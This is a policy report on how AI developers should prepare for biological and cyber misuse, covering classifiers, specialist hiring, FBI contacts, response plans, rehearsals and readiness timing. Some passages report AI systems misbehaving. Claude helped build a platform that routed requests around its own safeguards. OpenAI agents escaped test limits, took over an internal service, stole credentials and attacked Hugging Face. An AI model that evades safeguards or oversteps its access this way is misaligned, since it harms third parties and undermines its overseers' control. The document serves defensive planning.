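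Anthropic built the classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so by design it let most of this toxin work through. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts who considered AI's chief threat to be the help it gives less skilled people and states. But the people in Anthropic's cases were working scientists, and a classifier tuned for beginners will miss much of what they do.

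Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules, so it did not have to prove anything about weapons. If a scientist in Boston had asked for the same help, those rules would not have applied. Anthropic would have had to act on its biological judgement alone, and defend that judgement if the scientist appealed.

### The 30-day sweep

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential, meaning the work could be used for good or harm. The company didn't say how many had this potential. McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, nonetheless described all 35 as potentially concerning.

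The sweep gives a rough idea of the workload. If a specialist needed two working days to understand each effort (an invented figure), 35 efforts would take 70 working days, or more than three people working full-time for a month. Later sweeps would go faster because many projects would already be familiar. But this one covered only institutions linked to adversarial states, and a developer also has to watch for individuals and for scientists elsewhere.

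### How outside experts read the cases

Andrew Weber, who ran the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, reviewed the report before its release. In Volz's New York Times story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Weber called the findings examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, also reviewed the report and thought it supported concerns that bad actors were covertly using AI to build pathogens.

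Koblentz disagreed and warned Gounder against concluding from these cases that any country is running a covert weapons programme. The pathogens occur naturally and threaten public health today, so studying them isn't suspicious by itself. The American military also funds research on infectious diseases. The scientists may have used false accounts to keep their work secret, or because they wanted the best tool for their careers. A second biosecurity expert, who asked to remain anonymous, also thought the cases could be legitimate research.

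Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Weber may know more than he can say, but Jacob Klein of Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. The users had no right to be on the service, so this uncertainty matters little for a ban, but it matters a great deal for what a developer tells a government. An official who reads "weapons developer" may act very differently from one who reads "virologist at a military institute, purpose unknown".

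Some scientists doubt that AI companies are competent to make these judgements. An anonymous biologist complained in a June 2026 essay, *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk but shows little public evidence of biological competence. The essay predates the five cases, which are at least some evidence of that competence. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a different objection in an Associated Press story, which WDBO ran as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. He was uncomfortable that companies have to make such value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. Hiring biologists can address the complaint about competence but not the lack of democratic oversight.

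### The work that needs a biologist

Reviewers need rules for handling flags. OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* describes a role that helps write these rules and also designs the route for passing on difficult cases and the criteria for vetting scientists. The role calls for someone who thinks about "actor, environment, and trajectory" as well as the text of a prompt. A rule might let reviewers clear questions about how a licensed vaccine works, but require them to send any plan to make a virus spread more easily to a specialist, regardless of who submits it.

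Reviewers then apply the rules. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Bio Harms*, the analyst runs this process from detection to escalation. Investigators take the cases that remain unclear. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)* (2026) and Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (2026) describe nearly the same job, in which a specialist in biological or chemical weapons searches large datasets with SQL and Python. (CBRN-E stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive.)

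The hardest judgements go to a senior scientist. In Anthropic's *Threat Intel Manager, CBRN-E & Advanced Weapons* (2026), this manager personally leads cases that could be curiosity, legitimate research or a real attempt to build a weapon, helps decide on enforcement, and briefs government officials. The manager would also be well placed to advise on a referral, because the lawyers can't judge how soon a project might endanger anyone.

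| Post | Experience required | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, policy manager | At least 7 years, or equivalent depth | $261,000–290,000 |
| OpenAI, investigator | At least 5 years, or equivalent education | $230,400–425,000 |
| Anthropic, investigator | Deep expertise in a relevant field | $230,000–290,000 |
| Anthropic, manager | Senior expert who has led analysts or investigators | $375,000–455,000 |

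Anthropic listed the manager's job in July 2026, two months after it found most of the five cases. According to the posting, the manager will turn "a promising start into a rigorous program". Anthropic had warned about biological weapons for years, yet it was still building its team when the cases arose.

### OpenAI's preparations and trusted access

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the company's "High" level, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice with basic training to create a biological threat. OpenAI had consulted experts on biological weapons and terrorism to work out how misuse might happen, and had employed people with master's degrees and doctorates in biology to create and check test data. Automated monitors blocked unsafe answers and flagged suspicious activity for further review, by people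 where necessary. The company said it "may" notify the police in egregious cases.

A month later, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with safeguards of this kind. *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), called the safeguards a commendable step but warned that the real test was how they performed in practice. A month would not have been enough to hire anyone, but OpenAI could meet its own deadline because it had been tracking its models' abilities for two years.

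Blocking dangerous answers also blocks honest scientists, so OpenAI planned fuller access for vetted institutions. It did not launch GPT-Rosalind, a model specialised in the life sciences, until ten months after the June 2025 announcement, and then only for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) names Amgen and Moderna among the first users. Eligible organisations elsewhere got access on 11 September 2026, the day after Anthropic published its five cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* presents a related scheme for vetted developers and government partners who work on defences against biological threats.

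OpenAI runs a separate programme for scientists who want to use its general models for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe research that fits their institution's mission. The institution must have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must also tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

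A clerk can check a passport and a company register, but it takes a biologist to notice that a skin clinic has no obvious need for help with a haemorrhagic fever virus. The biologist can ask for publications, a grant number or the approval of the institution's biosafety committee. However, the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's second case apparently worked at a credible institution, which might have supplied respectable paperwork. The 24-hour reporting rule works only if the customer notices the misuse and wants to report it. OpenAI's policy manager is also expected to design repeat checks, and these should look at what a customer has done with the access.

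Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. If painkiller researchers and weapons developers send the same request, a classifier that uses only the text can't allow one and block the other.

### Finding the people

AI developers have few biosecurity experts to hire. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 20,000 microbiologists. Only a small share of them work on weapons or biosecurity, though the bureau publishes no separate figure for this group. A doctorate in the life sciences takes about six years after a first degree, so most candidates have spent at least ten years at university. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* job, which involves attacking the company's own safeguards, also requires eight years of technical experience.

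Developers compete with each other for biosecurity specialists. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 open jobs at Anthropic in July to prevent misuse in areas including chemistry, explosives and nuclear weapons. OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. Axios concluded that talent was flocking to companies instead of the government. This could hurt the developers, since each specialist they hire from an agency leaves the government with one fewer official who can understand their warnings.

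The postings suggest that recruitment is ongoing. OpenAI was advertising for an investigator of biological misuse by July 2025 and again in March 2026. Anthropic was advertising for a *Technical Threat Investigator, Safeguards (CBRN)* by August 2025 and for a similar role in March 2026. The companies may have been expanding their teams, replacing people who left, or failing to fill the same job.

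Requiring a security clearance adds further delay and reduces the number of candidates. OpenAI's investigator must be eligible for one and so must be a US citizen, but about a quarter of new American doctorates in biology go to people on temporary visas. Anthropic treats an active Top Secret clearance as an advantage but doesn't require it. That seems the better rule for a first hire, because the company can start using a biologist's judgement while it applies for the clearance.

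Given the hiring times cited earlier for experienced investigators, a developer should allow at least eight or nine months before its first specialist works independently, and up to about eight more if the clearance process starts only then. It can save some time by recruiting biologists without requiring experience in investigating online abuse. A virologist can learn enough SQL to search conversations in a few months, but a fraud investigator can't learn virology in that time. When OpenAI tested its safeguards, most people who were good at breaking models couldn't judge whether the answers were dangerous, and most biologists couldn't break the models, so it paired them for the most sophisticated tests. A developer could pair investigators with biologists in the same way.

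### Handling hazardous and secret knowledge

Unlike nuclear weapons secrets, much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in published papers. A developer can therefore start guarding against biological misuse before any of its staff have clearances.

In the United States, anyone who keeps or works with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, has to register with the government, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. An AI developer can read conversations about such a virus without registering, but would have to register to test in a laboratory whether a model helps people grow it. OpenAI avoided this requirement by planning its laboratory studies of novices around harmless substitute tasks.

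Export law can also apply inside a developer's office. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign employee in California may count as an export and require a licence. Published information is generally exempt, but an unpublished method in a user's conversation may not be. Before the first such conversation arrives, the lawyers should decide which reviewers may open it.

The developer also needs to protect its own documents. A complete list of what reviewers should look for would help someone build a weapon, or at least avoid detection. Reviewers can work from general categories while a few specialists keep the detailed list on a restricted system that logs who opens it. Case reports should describe a dangerous method only as precisely as the next reader needs. A cautious biologist will often write "a change that may increase spread" without naming the change.

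### Calling the FBI

In the United States, the person to call about a suspected biological weapon is the weapons-of-mass-destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Each of the more than 50 field offices has an agent in this role, who gets to know local laboratories, universities and companies. Businesses that make DNA to order already report suspicious orders to these coordinators, as federal guidance has advised since 2010.

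A developer should meet its local FBI coordinator before it has anything to report. The night-time number it gives the FBI should reach its biologist, since the coordinator's first questions will be about the science: whether the person being reported could really make the agent, whether they seem to have a laboratory or only a plan, and how long the next step would take. The two sides should also agree on who alerts health authorities if a release may already have happened. Arranging all this could take a few weeks, which makes it one of the least demanding preparations available.

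The law limits what the developer can say on that call. The emergency exception described earlier would probably cover disclosures about a user who appears to be growing a pathogen to infect people. It fits the September cases poorly, because a grant application for research at an institute rarely shows a danger that requires disclosure without delay. Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with government authorities but didn't explain its legal basis for doing so. A developer could have its biologist and lawyers sort a dozen invented cases beforehand by whether they warrant an immediate call, a general warning that omits user conversations, or no report.

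A local coordinator can do little about a scientist in another country. The FBI can pass the matter to its headquarters or to foreign partners, but this takes time, as the arrest in Brazil showed. When the concern is a state laboratory, the developer's contacts at intelligence agencies and in allied governments will often be more useful.

### Advisers, shared panels and AI reviewers

A developer that can't hire quickly can pay outside scientists for advice. They are good at writing rules, designing tests and giving second opinions, and OpenAI used them at every stage of its preparations. They are less suited to daily cases, because an adviser with a university job can't answer flags all night and may not be allowed to read users' conversations. A contract can solve part of this if it covers confidentiality, response times and conflicts of interest, such as a virologist judging a rival's project.

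Outsiders can also check the developer's own conclusions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objected that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of the non-public evidence behind its judgement of that model's chemical and biological risks, and called for an assessor with access to all of that evidence. An outside biologist could similarly read the full files on the five cases and report, without naming anyone, whether Anthropic's account was fair.

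Several developers could share a panel of specialists, which would spread the cost of hiring scarce experts. It would also help with offenders who move between companies. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic saw the requests that reached Claude, while a competitor received the ones Claude refused. Gounder points out that Anthropic didn't say which model received them or whether it answered. A panel that saw both sets of requests could judge the project better than either company. The think tank RAND also favours wide cooperation across industries, in a plan that Axios summarised in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). But the panel would have to stay within the privacy and antitrust limits described earlier. Developers needed 20 months for their existing sharing agreement, so they probably couldn't assemble a panel during an emergency.

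AI models know a great deal of biology, and they are the only reviewers whose number a developer can increase overnight. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*, in Time, describes an April 2025 study in which models outperformed virologists with doctorates at solving practical laboratory problems. Today's models are far stronger. A model can also translate a grant application, look up the applicants' papers and put six weeks of requests in order within minutes.

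Reviewing these cases takes more than knowledge of biology, however. Claude helped build the platform that routed questions around Claude's own safeguards because each task came with an innocent explanation. A reviewing model would see more than Claude did, including the account's history and its links to other accounts, but it could still accept a good cover story. It is safer for the model to gather context and rank cases, and for a person to decide whether to ban a scientist or call the FBI.

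A developer can test such a reviewer on closed cases with the outcomes removed. The test should include ordinary research by foreign institutes, to measure how many honest scientists the model would flag as suspicious, and projects split across many accounts, to check whether it can recognize the pieces as one project. Biologists have to decide the right answers, so the developer needs at least a few of them in place before it has the software.

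## Writing and rehearsing the response plan

A response plan specifies who makes each decision during an incident and how quickly. Without one, a developer's investigators, lawyers and biologists can spend a night finding out whether any of them has the authority to suspend a large customer. A small team could probably write a first version in a month, since the plan consists mostly of decisions. That version will contain mistakes that only a rehearsal or a real incident will reveal.

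### What the plan decides

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal by researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes five ways a developer can restrict a model after its release: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use it, removing an ability, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. In the paper's biological example, the developer finds evidence that somebody is using the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. Safety-critical customers also need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, in case the developer shuts the model down completely. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage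 frontier AI risks* (2024) adds that a developer can use these restrictions well only if it has set thresholds for them and logs activity continuously.

In April 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) replaced its 2012 guidance on computer security incidents. The new version spreads the work of response across the whole organisation, including the managers who set policy and the staff who keep track of its systems, whereas the old one described a cycle that a specialist team runs when something goes wrong. NIST also asks organisations to preserve the integrity of their evidence and to set criteria for declaring a recovery complete. It wrote the guidance for companies defending their own computers, so an AI developer's plan also has to cover the decisions that arise when a customer is the offender.

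The plan should sort incidents by severity, because handling a spammer requires different people than handling a suspected weapon. The levels below are an invented example.

| Level | Example | Who may act without asking | Work starts within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, routine | One account sends spam | Reviewer bans the account | A day |
| 2, serious | Linked accounts run a fraud | Investigator bans all of them | 4 hours |
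| 3, severe | A large customer's account is attacking a hospital | On-call lead suspends the customer and calls an agency | 30 minutes |
| 4, critical | Any user can get past the safeguards on dangerous biology | On-call lead blocks the subject for everyone for 24 hours; head of safety may withdraw the model | 15 minutes |

This gives the on-call lead a lot of power, but only over steps the developer can undo. If the suspension was wrong, the developer can restore the customer's access in the morning, though it may lose the contract. The block ends after 24 hours unless a senior manager renews it, so somebody has to make a proper decision the next day. Sales staff can explain who the customer is, but they shouldn't have a veto. The lead still has to follow the lawyer-approved disclosure rules before telling an agency anything about a user.

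O'Brien and colleagues also consider letting each of several people stop a system on their own, as at Toyota, where any worker on the production line could pull a cord to halt it. Giving more people this power means more mistaken stops, which is a reason to let them make only short, reversible stops.

Each decision needs a named person and at least two deputies, preferably in different time zones. The dispute over when officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive before the Fable 5 order shows why. The contact list should include mobile numbers for the deputies, cloud companies, outside lawyers and agencies. Staff need a copy they can open when the company's network is down.

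### How OpenAI and Hugging Face responded in July 2026

OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face without a user behind the attack. The incident is still useful evidence about response, because both companies published far more detailed timelines than developers usually give for misuse.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
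| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
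| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI learns that its agents attacked Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack on its systems. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials from the same set because its attacker had stolen them.

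Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. If it had already found that name by 17 July and the two companies had compared indicators of compromise, they might have discovered the connection three days earlier, when the agents were still active inside OpenAI's research systems. A plan should therefore tell staff to exchange indicators whenever another company reports an attack, even if they are calling because they think their own company may be a victim.

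OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, which checked OpenAI's main findings. It also had METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, examine the models' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. A developer that wants specialists available at short notice, including on weekends, needs a retainer that covers what they may read and publish.

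OpenAI published its 37-page technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility. Hugging Face had published a technical timeline on 27 July, 11 days after its first disclosure, though it had fewer systems to investigate and no model training to explain. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, complained at the time that OpenAI still hadn't said when it realised its models were responsible. A plan can set a date for publishing a first technical account, so other companies can check their systems while the investigation continues.

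### Where the response broke down

On 27 June OpenAI's responders had traced the suspicious activity to the test and knew that agents were passing messages through an internal service, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't necessary. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) treats OpenAI's report as evidence of a failed response, which seems fair for this decision. The staff couldn't have known that an attack would follow, but they could have paused the test with little disruption while they found out more.

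OpenAI has since reversed the default. Its monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. The same rule would suit misuse, with a temporary account block instead of a pause.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch a different one.

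Information also failed to reach the people in charge. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the early signals. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a team had seen the agents' messages and internet access in late May, but that their significance wasn't apparent to the leaders handling the incident on 5 July. An on-call lead should be able to search earlier alerts and case notes before deciding that something is new or harmless.

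Weekend timing probably slowed OpenAI's response. Its alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on weekends. The last came at 12:03 UTC, just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC. In those five and a half hours, the agents read hundreds of internal secrets and gained control of more machines. Hugging Face also lost time on a weekend. Its tools connected the signs of an attack, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the alert wasn't marked critical, so the system didn't page the on-call team immediately. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages someone within minutes on any day.

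The responders also needed a safe place to talk, because the agents had got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and could have read any discussion there of how to remove them. A plan should name a separate channel and specify when staff should switch to it.

The plan should have responders copy the evidence before they delete a hostile account or wipe a machine, unless the delay would let the harm continue. Otherwise they may destroy the only record of who else was affected. OpenAI found the stolen Hugging Face credentials because it had preserved the files in the outside account. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs it had retrieved from a third party's system while stopping the intrusion.

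OpenAI also returned to normal too early. On 5 and 6 July it fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and on 7 July it resumed testing. By the next day the agents had regained internet access by another route. Even after the full response began, OpenAI took until 29 July to find and shut down one remaining version from the affected family of models. Before closing an incident, a developer should be able to explain the cause, account for every linked system or user, and show that it has warned the victims. Someone outside the response team should approve the closure. In a misuse case, the developer should also check a month later for returning users.

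Most of this account comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to review only events from 7 to 13 July. Their review therefore excluded the decision of 27 June and the response from 19 July onwards. Outsiders learned a great deal about how the agents behaved but much less about why people let them continue.

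### When the safeguards refuse the defenders

Hugging Face needed AI to analyse the attack because the log held more than 17,000 events. It first submitted the material, including real attack commands and malicious code, to commercial models. According to its technical report, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of the work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards couldn't distinguish a responder from an attacker.

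Hugging Face analyzed the logs with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials in the logs left Hugging Face's systems. The company advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it.

The refusals had a reason, because if a developer removed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be handling an emergency, attackers would make that claim too, just as the spies of September 2025 claimed to be testing security. The developer therefore has to establish who the defenders are before an emergency.

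Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, argues in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading developer gives genuine responders a verified way around the safeguards. OpenAI had a trusted access programme for cyber defenders, but OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July, after the attack was over, that Hugging Face had been admitted to it. A programme that takes weeks to approve an applicant is little use to a company under attack. Developers could approve hospitals, power companies and specialist response firms in advance, and staff a phone line at night for any they have missed.

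However, attackers will try to steal approved accounts. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a company considers keeping a model open to approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. Developers should therefore give responder access to named people, require them to confirm an incident before the access is turned on, and remove it after a few days.

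A developer's safeguards could also hinder its own investigators. If the biologist on duty asks a public model to summarise a suspect's virology questions, the biological classifier may block the request. Investigators need an approved internal version of the model that they have already tried on old cases.

### Rehearsing a biological case

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through a staged incident while an organiser gives them new information. The following invented exercise covers 24 hours and takes about four hours to run. It starts on a Saturday evening, when a classifier flags a contract laboratory, one of the developer's larger customers. The laboratory uses the model through a cloud company.

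| Time | New information | Decision | Failure it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19:00 | A series of requests seems aimed at making a virus spread more easily | How severe is this, and who gets a call? | The flag waits until Monday |
| 20:00 | The reviewer can't judge the science | Who replaces the biologist, who isn't answering? | The deputy has no permission to read the conversations |
| 21:00 | The oldest logs are due for deletion at midnight | Who stops the deletion? | Nobody knows the cloud company's night number |
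| 22:00 | The user mentions a delivery on Monday | Ban the account, block biology only, or keep watching? | A sales director overrules the on-call lead |
| 23:00 | The biologist thinks the user could do the work | May the company call the FBI, and what may it disclose? | The lawyer and biologist give the FBI different accounts |
| 01:00 | The user's method of getting past the safeguards works for everyone | Restrict the model worldwide? | Nobody has a list of hospitals that need an exemption |
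| 08:00 | The laboratory says this is approved vaccine research and sends documents | Restore access? | Nobody knows who can check the documents |
| 19:00 | The FBI has no further questions | Close the case? | The team forgets the linked accounts and the global block |

The organiser should secretly decide whether the laboratory is innocent, and vary the answer between exercises. If the customer always turns out to be building a weapon, staff will learn to ban customers without weighing the evidence. When the customer is innocent, staff also have to apologise to them and correct what they told the FBI.

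The developer should have participants make real phone calls for part of the exercise, instead of only saying whom they would call, because some of the numbers in the plan may be out of date. The organiser can also remove a key person halfway through, or announce that the company's chat system is unsafe. If an agency has agreed to take part, participants can call its night line, saying on every call that this is an exercise so that nobody sends out officers.

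Talking through the plan can't show whether the technical controls work, so engineers should separately ban a test account, time how long the account takes to lose access on every product and cloud platform, and practise restoring its access.

### What earlier exercises found

In June 2024, CISA ran the US government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents, with more than 50 specialists. It ran a larger one that September. Participants worked on how companies and agencies would share information, and CISA used the lessons in the playbook it published in January 2025. Both exercises concerned attacks on AI systems, so they offer little evidence about how a developer would handle a customer who uses a working model to cause harm. Developers have published little about their own rehearsals.

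In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran a much larger exercise, Crimson Contagion, which simulated a flu pandemic that began in China. Federal agencies were confused about who was in charge, and states had trouble working out how to request supplies. The department finished a draft report that October, but many of the same problems reappeared when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

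The exercise had found real weaknesses, but there was little time to fix them. After an exercise, a developer should give each failure an owner and a deadline, then repeat the part that failed. Some fixes are quick, such as adding a missing phone number. If the exercise shows that the company has only one biologist, adding a second could take most of a year.

### Measures an outside judge could ask for

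A regulator, insurer or large customer can learn more from a few measurements than from reading the plan.

| Measure | How to check it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from flag to human review | Compare timestamps for a random sample, by severity | Software closes difficult flags before the clock starts |
| Time from review to ban | Time the loss of access on every product | Staff delay recording the review until they are ready to ban |
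| Share of banned users who return | Send testers back under new identities | The developer counts only those it catches |
| Time to reach a named official at night | Have the judge choose the night and watch the call | Staff know the date in advance |

The judge should ask for the slowest cases as well as the typical ones. Suppose a developer reviews 95 of 100 severe flags within 20 minutes and leaves the other five until Monday. Its median looks excellent, but one of those five could be the case that matters. The developer should report night and weekend times separately for the same reason.

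Banned users who return are the hardest to count. Suppose a developer catches 100 of them in a quarter, and in a test its systems catch 13 of 20 people posing as returning offenders. If real offenders are equally easy to catch, the developer catches about 65 percent of them, and the true number is about 154. But with only 20 testers, the real detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 82 percent, so the true number could be anywhere from about 120 to 230. Skilled offenders may be harder to catch than the testers, so even 230 could be too low. Dividing the estimate by the number of people banned gives the share who return.

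For the night call, the judge should ask both the official and the developer's on-call lead what they could do in the next hour, because someone who answers quickly may not have the authority to act. If either has to wait until morning for permission, the time to reach someone with authority runs until that permission arrives.

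## Deciding when to start and what can wait

A rehearsal needs people and working systems, and some of those take more than a year to put in place. How early a developer has to start depends on which tasks must be finished before others can begin and on how much warning it gets before a dangerous capability reaches its users.

### The combined timetable

The table below collects the lead times from the earlier sections. "Measured" means the figure comes from official statistics or from the published start and end dates of a real case. "Inferred" means it is an estimate from surveys, similar industries or partial dates. "Unknown" means nobody has published enough to support a number.

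| Task | Lead time | Basis | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact at the nearest FBI field office | A few weeks | Inferred | Nothing |
| First response plan | 1 month | Inferred | Nothing |
| Consumer terms | 1–2 months | Inferred | Nothing |
| Logs for ordinary customers | 1–2 months | Inferred | Terms that allow storage |
| Direct contact with a foreign police force | 2 months at most | Measured | Referral rules |
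| Identity checks | 1–3 months | Inferred | Contract with a checking company |
| European data protection assessment | 1–6 months | Inferred | A design for the monitoring |
| Ban records and cut-off on every product | 2–6 months | Inferred | Terms with cloud companies |
| Business and cloud contracts | 3–12 months | Inferred | The other side's signature |
| Monitoring of zero-retention customers | 6 months or more | Inferred | New contracts |
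| Testing agreement with a government institute | 7–10 months | Measured | Nothing |
| Experienced investigator or biologist | 8–9 months or more | Inferred | Nothing |
| Links between accounts | 4–12 months | Inferred | Logs, and someone to confirm cases |
| Facility clearance | 6–12 months | Inferred | A sponsor |
| Top Secret clearance for one employee | About 8 months | Measured | Facility clearance |
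| Nuclear classifier | 16 months | Measured | A willing agency |
| Sharing agreement among developers | 20 months | Measured | Agreement among rivals |
| Officials' trust in the developer's warnings | Unknown | Unknown | Past dealings |

Most of the figures labeled "measured" are based on one or two cases, so they are less reliable than the label suggests. Hiring time affects the plan most, and its figure is inferred from surveys of other companies. A developer can replace that estimate with its own figure after a few hires.

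Many of these tasks can run at the same time. Lawyers can rewrite the terms while engineers set up the logs and recruiters look for investigators. But software that links accounts learns from cases of abuse that an investigator has confirmed, so building it has to wait for the first experienced investigator, and a full technical rehearsal has to wait until the software works. Getting the investigator takes eight or nine months, building the software takes four to 12, and rehearsing and repairing what fails takes perhaps one or two. Together, these steps take 13 to 23 months.

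Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path. A delay to any task on it delays the whole project, and finishing other tasks early doesn't bring the end date forward. A developer that finishes its identity checks early but takes an extra two months to choose an investigator will be ready two months late. It can save about six months by moving an experienced person from its security team, who would need only two or three months of training.

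A developer that wants a biologist who can read classified intelligence faces a second long sequence of steps. It can hire the biologist while the government examines the company, but the biologist's own clearance takes about eight more months after that examination ends. The total is 16 to 20 months if the developer already has a sponsor.

### A rule for when to start

Being ready early costs money, because the developer pays for staff and systems before the dangerous capability arrives. Being late is usually worse, because people can misuse the capability while nobody is equipped to stop them. In this section, the capability arrives on the day customers can first use it, c is the cost of each month the developer is ready early, and h is the harm from each month the developer is late.

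Now suppose the developer considers being ready one month later than planned. If the capability hasn't arrived by then, the developer saves c. If it has, the delay costs h. Let F be the chance that the capability has arrived by the readiness date. On average, the extra month saves c × (1 − F) and costs h × F. While F is small, waiting is worthwhile. F rises as time passes, and the best readiness date is the one on which the saving and the cost are equal:

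c × (1 − F) = h × F, which gives F = c / (c + h).

Shopkeepers use the same reasoning to decide how much to stock when they don't know how many customers will come. The developer then subtracts the lead time from the readiness date to find when work has to start.

Suppose each month of being ready too early costs a developer $1 million and each month of being ready too late costs $19 million. The developer should then be ready by the date on which there is a 5 percent chance that the capability has arrived, because 1/(1 + 19) is 5 percent. If that date is six months away and preparation takes 15 months (nine to get an investigator working, five to link accounts and one to rehearse), work should have begun nine months ago.

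These figures are all invented, but they show how early a developer may need to start. If the chance of arrival is the same every month, a 5 percent chance within six months means about 0.85 percent a month. At that rate, the capability will more likely than not take over six and a half years to arrive, yet the developer is already nine months behind. If the developer starts today, the chance that the capability arrives before it is ready is about 12 percent instead of 5.

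A developer that has missed its starting date should begin at once, because the expected loss grows with every month it waits. It can also delay the threat by holding the model back or limiting it to vetted users. Holding back a model that is ready for release for a month is worthwhile if doing so costs less than the $19 million of harm it prevents.

### What the rule leaves out

The result depends heavily on whose losses the developer counts. Most of the harm from a cyberattack or an engineered virus falls on people who have no contract with the developer. If the developer counts only the $3 million it would bear itself, out of the $19 million total, F rises to 25 percent. At the same monthly chance as before, it takes about 34 months to reach that level, so the developer would start work 19 months from now. Counting all the losses, it should have started nine months ago. Anyone judging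 a developer's timetable should ask what value of h it uses and whose losses that value includes.

The rule also treats every month of delay as equally bad, but harm from biological misuse may build up slowly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a threat model in which someone would need to use the model for weeks or months to make a weapon. The experts cited in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) likewise expected most of the danger to come from long projects with repeated questions. A developer that started late but kept its logs might therefore still catch such a user. A hacker can copy an entire database in an afternoon, so a delay in preparing for cyberattacks does damage from the first day.

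Lead times are uncertain too. If the developer knew the arrival date exactly and was unsure only about the lead time, by the same arithmetic it should allow enough time that the work would overrun in only one case in 20, which means planning for a slow build rather than an average one.

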